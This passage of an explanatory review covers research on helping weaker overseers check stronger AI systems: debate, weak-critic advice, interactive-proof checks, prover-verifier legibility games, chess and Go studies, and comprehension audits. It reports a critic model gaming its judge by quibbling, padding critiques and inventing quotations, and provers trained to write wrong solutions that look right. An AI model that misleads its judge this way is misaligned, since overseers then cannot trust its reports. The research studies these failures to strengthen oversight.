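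But training did not make the critic honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting them rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded. It pointed out missing steps but also quibbled over the wording of problems. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its critiques to 150 words, which also limited how well it could explain a subtle error. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

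A further experiment weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its responses to 50 words. With this weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable and restored accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore help in training even if they add nothing when a judge evaluates finished answers.

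Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and others. In that experiment, the learner's solutions also became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues think the problems were too easy, since the learner could already solve most of them before training.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating 50 solutions per problem and 50 critiques of each, then selecting those that did best with the judge. On some tasks, selecting solutions only for the judge's approval lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reduced the damage. Selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. But in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, critics that did not train alongside the solver gave no benefit. Arcadia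 used only 28 problems, and selecting from a model's existing outputs may not reveal tricks that a learner would discover over a long training run, so an untrained critic may be enough for today's errors but not for those tricks.

### Advice from a weaker model

All these protocols end with a verdict from the judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), the weaker model only has to offer advice. The stronger model answers a question, the weaker one comments, and the stronger one revises its answer. A comment such as "check the case where x is zero" can help even if the critic can't solve the problem.

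A model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.7 per cent of 60 competition mathematics problems by itself, and 75.0 per cent after advice from a model that scored 40.0 per cent. The gain was only two problems. On a test of following instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent.

Some of this improvement may come from having a second attempt. With 16 tries at each instruction-following question, the strong model succeeded at least once on 77.8 per cent of questions without advice and 90.8 per cent with it. It still reached 88.0 per cent when the advice was chosen, where possible, because it had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On hard science questions, the three figures were 83.8, 90.4 and 83.3 per cent, so good advice clearly mattered there. The study did not test the model revising its answers without advice.

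Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model to do without the critic. They adjusted it so that the probabilities it gave to each next word without the critic's advice moved towards those it gave with the advice. Its average accuracy on science questions rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7 per cent, but fell back to 39.3 by the end of training.

This training kept only advice that was relevant and had led to a correct revision, so it needs an answer key. An overseer without one can still ask for a revision after weak advice, but can't tell whether the new answer is better than the old one.

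### Questioning one model

An overseer may have only one model to question and no critic. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when questioning a model can justify accepting its claim. They treat this as an interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks that a false claim would probably fail. The prover is a language model, and the verifier is a person who may make mistakes.

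A check counts as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however cleverly the model answers. A request for clarification can suggest what to check next but is not itself evidence. In the timetable example, the organiser could check requirements chosen at random. If there are 300 requirements and only one clash, each check has a 1 in 300 chance of finding it, and 300 random checks would miss it 37 per cent of the time. Going through the list once would be better, because it takes the same number of checks and is certain to find the clash.

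Some tasks allow much stronger checks. Suppose a model claims that multiplying two large tables of numbers, A and B, gives a third table, C. The reviewer can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. The two always match if C is right and differ at least half the time if any entry is wrong, so a wrong table passes five such checks at most one time in 32. For tables of 100 by 100, computing C the usual way takes a million multiplications, while five checks need at most 150,000.

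Human mistakes limit how many checks are worth doing. If the reviewer gets 2 per cent of checks wrong, a correct table passes five checks about 90 per cent of the time but 20 checks only 67 per cent. The same error rate raises a wrong table's chance of passing five checks only slightly, to about 3.5 per cent. Zhang and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for any strategy the model might use, and show when several small checks are more reliable than one large one.

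An overseer who can't solve the task or see inside the model can still have good grounds for accepting its answer. But someone has to supply a check with a known chance of catching errors and an estimate of how often people carry out that check wrongly. The study had no human participants, so its error rates for people are assumptions.

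## Can people be helped to follow work beyond their own?

Critics, debates and random checks can help a person decide whether to accept an answer, but the person may still not understand it. To improve understanding, engineers can train the learner to make its work easier to follow, or people can become more skilled by studying that work.

### Solutions that a small model can check

Training a model only to get answers right can make its work harder to read. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school mathematics and rewarded only correct final answers. The model solved more problems, but it began to solve each one in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People had 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, and according to OpenAI, where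 the team worked, they made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy was a game between two models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. Training repeats two steps.

1. The team trains a fresh verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. After the first round, its examples include solutions that earlier provers wrote to fool it.

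2. The team trains the prover against this verifier. For each problem, an instruction tells the prover to be either helpful, which means writing a correct solution, or sneaky, which means writing a wrong one that looks right.

Suppose a helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem, and the verifier scores them 4, 2, 1 and 1. The first solution is 2 points above the average of 2, so it earns 2 if its answer is right and −2 if it is wrong. The other three each earn −1, even if they are right, because none scored above average. To earn a positive reward, a helpful prover therefore has to be correct in a way that the verifier can confirm. In the sneaky role, the top solution earns 2 for a wrong answer and −2 for a right one.

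Over successive rounds, sneaky provers needed more training to find errors that got past the verifier. People given 45 seconds per solution became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's work. By the end, they could judge it as well as solutions from the model before this training, and many more of the solutions were right. The main test had 75 judges and produced 15,983 judgments. The team excluded four of the judges because they did no better than chance.

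The prover trained only for correct answers still solved more problems. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

The size of the verifier mattered too. Training worked when the verifier had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining computation, but became unstable when it had used a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it.

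The judges in this experiment were short of time, not ability, since most adults can solve primary-school problems in a few minutes. The result therefore supports clearer writing for hurried overseers, but it doesn't show that clearer writing would let them check an advanced proof. The method also needs known answers, and it produces a model good at writing convincing errors. In a pilot, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions over successive rounds, but there were only ten judges, and they saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

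Kirchner and colleagues suggested using separate models to solve problems and explain the solutions. Kim and Lee (2026) do this in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They first train a solver for accuracy, then leave it unchanged and train a second model, a translator, to turn its solutions into a form that a weaker model can check. The solver no longer has to trade accuracy for clarity.

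The translation doesn't have to describe how the solver found its answer, as long as the argument holds up when someone checks it. This is useful because reading a model's reasoning is a less complete check than it used to be. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. But a translated argument supports only the answer, so an overseer learns little from it about whether the solver took a forbidden shortcut or was pursuing some other aim.

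### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Clear writing does not help much if the reader lacks the ideas behind the work. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and produced no explanation of its ideas. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for those ideas in the network's internal numbers.

They started from positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each concept, the team compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected, and looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

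v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the network's internal numbers for a position in the chosen line, z⁻ is the same for the matching position in a rejected line, and v·z is the weighted sum of those numbers. The method favours lists in which most of the weights are zero. If a weighted sum is consistently higher in the chosen line, it may track a reason for the choice, such as more active pieces. With the inequality reversed, it may track something that AlphaZero avoids.

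Many of these candidates were already familiar to chess players or applied to only one position, so the team filtered them twice. They first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's moves in the relevant positions. They trained it on some examples of the concept and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

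The team then tried to rebuild each remaining concept from patterns in 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games, and separately from patterns in the same number of positions from human games. They kept a concept only if they could consistently rebuild it better from AlphaZero's patterns, which removed another 27.1 per cent. About 1.7 per cent of candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The study reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

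| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small and the new puzzles may have been easier. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero games, so some of the gain could come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. But the scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

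The players' comments are better evidence of understanding. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated to the grandmaster's square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which in one line justified sacrificing the queen a few moves later. After studying the lines, the grandmaster could explain what the detour achieved. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it, and solved two of four new ones afterwards.

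The teaching did not work for another concept, which involved valuing space on the board above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in a different puzzle afterwards. The grandmaster had rejected a pawn advance because the opponent could answer with a rook move that kept the extra material. AlphaZero's search had found that the rook would be badly placed after that move.

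The study shows that some of the best players in the world can learn some concepts from a superhuman program. It gives little evidence of how much they could learn, because the team had selected concepts that were easy to teach to a program. It also gives little evidence about overseers with ordinary skill.

### Did Go players understand more or copy more?

Professional Go players have had years to study programs stronger than themselves. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) covers more than 5.8 million of their moves from 1950 to 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choices. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more previously unseen moves, and these became associated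 with better decisions.

Memory could explain part of this. A professional who memorised a program's opening would score well, because a similar program grades the moves. The first person to copy a move from a program could also be credited with a new move. But copying is a poor explanation for good moves late in a game, when the players have usually reached a position that neither could have prepared for. Since overall improvement could come from either memory or understanding, scoring those late moves separately would be a better test of understanding. Schut and colleagues similarly tested the grandmasters on new puzzles.

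When a program makes an unfamiliar move, an overseer who has only memorised its earlier moves can't check it, but one who understands what those moves were for may be able to judge it.

Letting a stronger system do the work, instead of studying it, can reduce people's understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they did not save much time.

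### Proofs that are correct but hard to understand

In 2026 AI systems began to prove major theorems faster than mathematicians could study the proofs. On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They object that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems used to be good landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new method. *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the medallists do not dispute that AI can solve major open problems. A Korean news report, *AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고* (홍, 2026), says they also stress that understanding takes time and contact between people.

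More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, but Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two critical replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood, and that some human proofs are already too long for any one person to absorb. He therefore sees a formally verified machine proof as another tool for mathematicians. Interpreting such a proof may take many of them, but that could force them to decide what is worth understanding.

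The other reply is by M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich. He agrees that understanding is the point of mathematics, but universities and journals have long rewarded people for the number of papers they produce. Doğan thinks it is strange to blame machines for becoming good at what those institutions reward, and says the medallists missed a chance to call for the institutions to change.

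A machine can find a proof first and people can explain it later. In 1996 a program written by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. Two years later, the mathematician Bernd Dahn published a reworked version that was easier to read. But the Robbins proof was short by the standards of 2026. Reading the 250,000 pages of the Riemann proof at 20 pages a day would take about 34 years.

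Nguyen's argument is strongest for theorems that have passed a complete formal check, because people can then rely on the result while they work out what it means. Without such a check, someone has to follow the proof to find out whether it is right, so understanding it and checking it are largely the same task.

### Testing whether staff understand their own research

In AI companies, people may approve research that they have barely read. Bodkin and colleagues cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code. They studied public AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. By June 2026, the number of review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of its early-2024 level on code with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent on other code. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output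 almost tripled. Reviewers may therefore have been commenting about as much as before, but on far more code.

Their proposal, from October 2026, is the comprehension audit, which resembles an oral examination for a research team. Each audit covers one piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. Expert auditors, preferably from outside the company, study the work and then call in the people responsible at short notice, so they have little time to cram. In a meeting of about 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on, how it can fail and how it changed along the way. The team may use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer the questions.

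The team must show that they thoroughly understand the design, the behaviour of the code and the process they followed, and that they know the findings and their analysis well. Nobody has to explain what happens inside a trained model beyond what the field already knows. Different people can answer for different parts, as long as someone can answer for each important part.

| Grade | When auditors give it | What follows |
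|---|---|---|
| Pass | The team can explain every important aspect, with at most minor gaps | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | The team has a gap in a less critical part, or lost knowledge when a colleague left | A deadline for closing the gap |
| Failure | The team has a serious gap in an important part, or a general pattern of poor understanding | A pause on all releases that depend on the work, until the team closes the gap |

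A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems and has to roll back affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the results should not affect anyone's performance review.

Auditors would examine only a sample, so the same arithmetic applies as when an overseer samples a learner's outputs. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 audits picked at random give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If 5 per cent would fail, 45 audits give a 90 per cent chance. The number of audits needed doesn't grow with the amount of work, which is useful when AI agents produce so much of it. But if auditors recognise only half of the failures, the chance in the first example drops from 99 to 90 per cent.

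Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would occupy two auditors full-time for about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditors' time (about 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time (about 7 per audit), not counting the time to introduce the auditors to the company and give them access to its systems. That is a modest amount of time for a large AI company, but people with the expertise to do the audits are scarce.

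Nobody has yet run such a pilot. Bodkin and colleagues accept that if one found no gaps, it could not show whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors had missed the gaps. The auditors could also measure the audit's false positive rate by examining some people who had deliberately not studied the work and counting how many passed.

### What understanding adds to a correctness check

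A correctness check covers only the question someone thought to ask. Suppose a learner's delivery route avoids a bridge, and the odometer confirms it is shorter than the old route. An overseer who knows the learner is avoiding roadworks on the bridge will ask for a new route when the roadworks end, but one who has seen only the odometer reading has no reason to. In mathematics, understanding helps people notice that a formal statement does not match what they meant, and see where else a method might work.

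Work still needs checking even when people understand it. Under the proposed audit rules, an error of scientific judgment doesn't count as a failure of understanding, so a team could pass even if it drew the wrong conclusion from its experiment. The nineteenth-century physicists who believed in the aether could have explained their theory very well, but it was wrong.

People also may not have time to understand everything. 홍 reports that OpenAI's agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Spending a minute on each would take a person 45,000 hours, or more than 22 years of full-time work. The mathematician Matt Baker twice prepared to write about AI's effect on research, but another major result arrived first each time. He decided to publish quick notes before the next one, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*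 (2026).

Sharing the reading among many people would save time, but someone would still have to understand how the parts fit together. An AI summary would be even faster, but the overseer would have to check whether it left out anything important.
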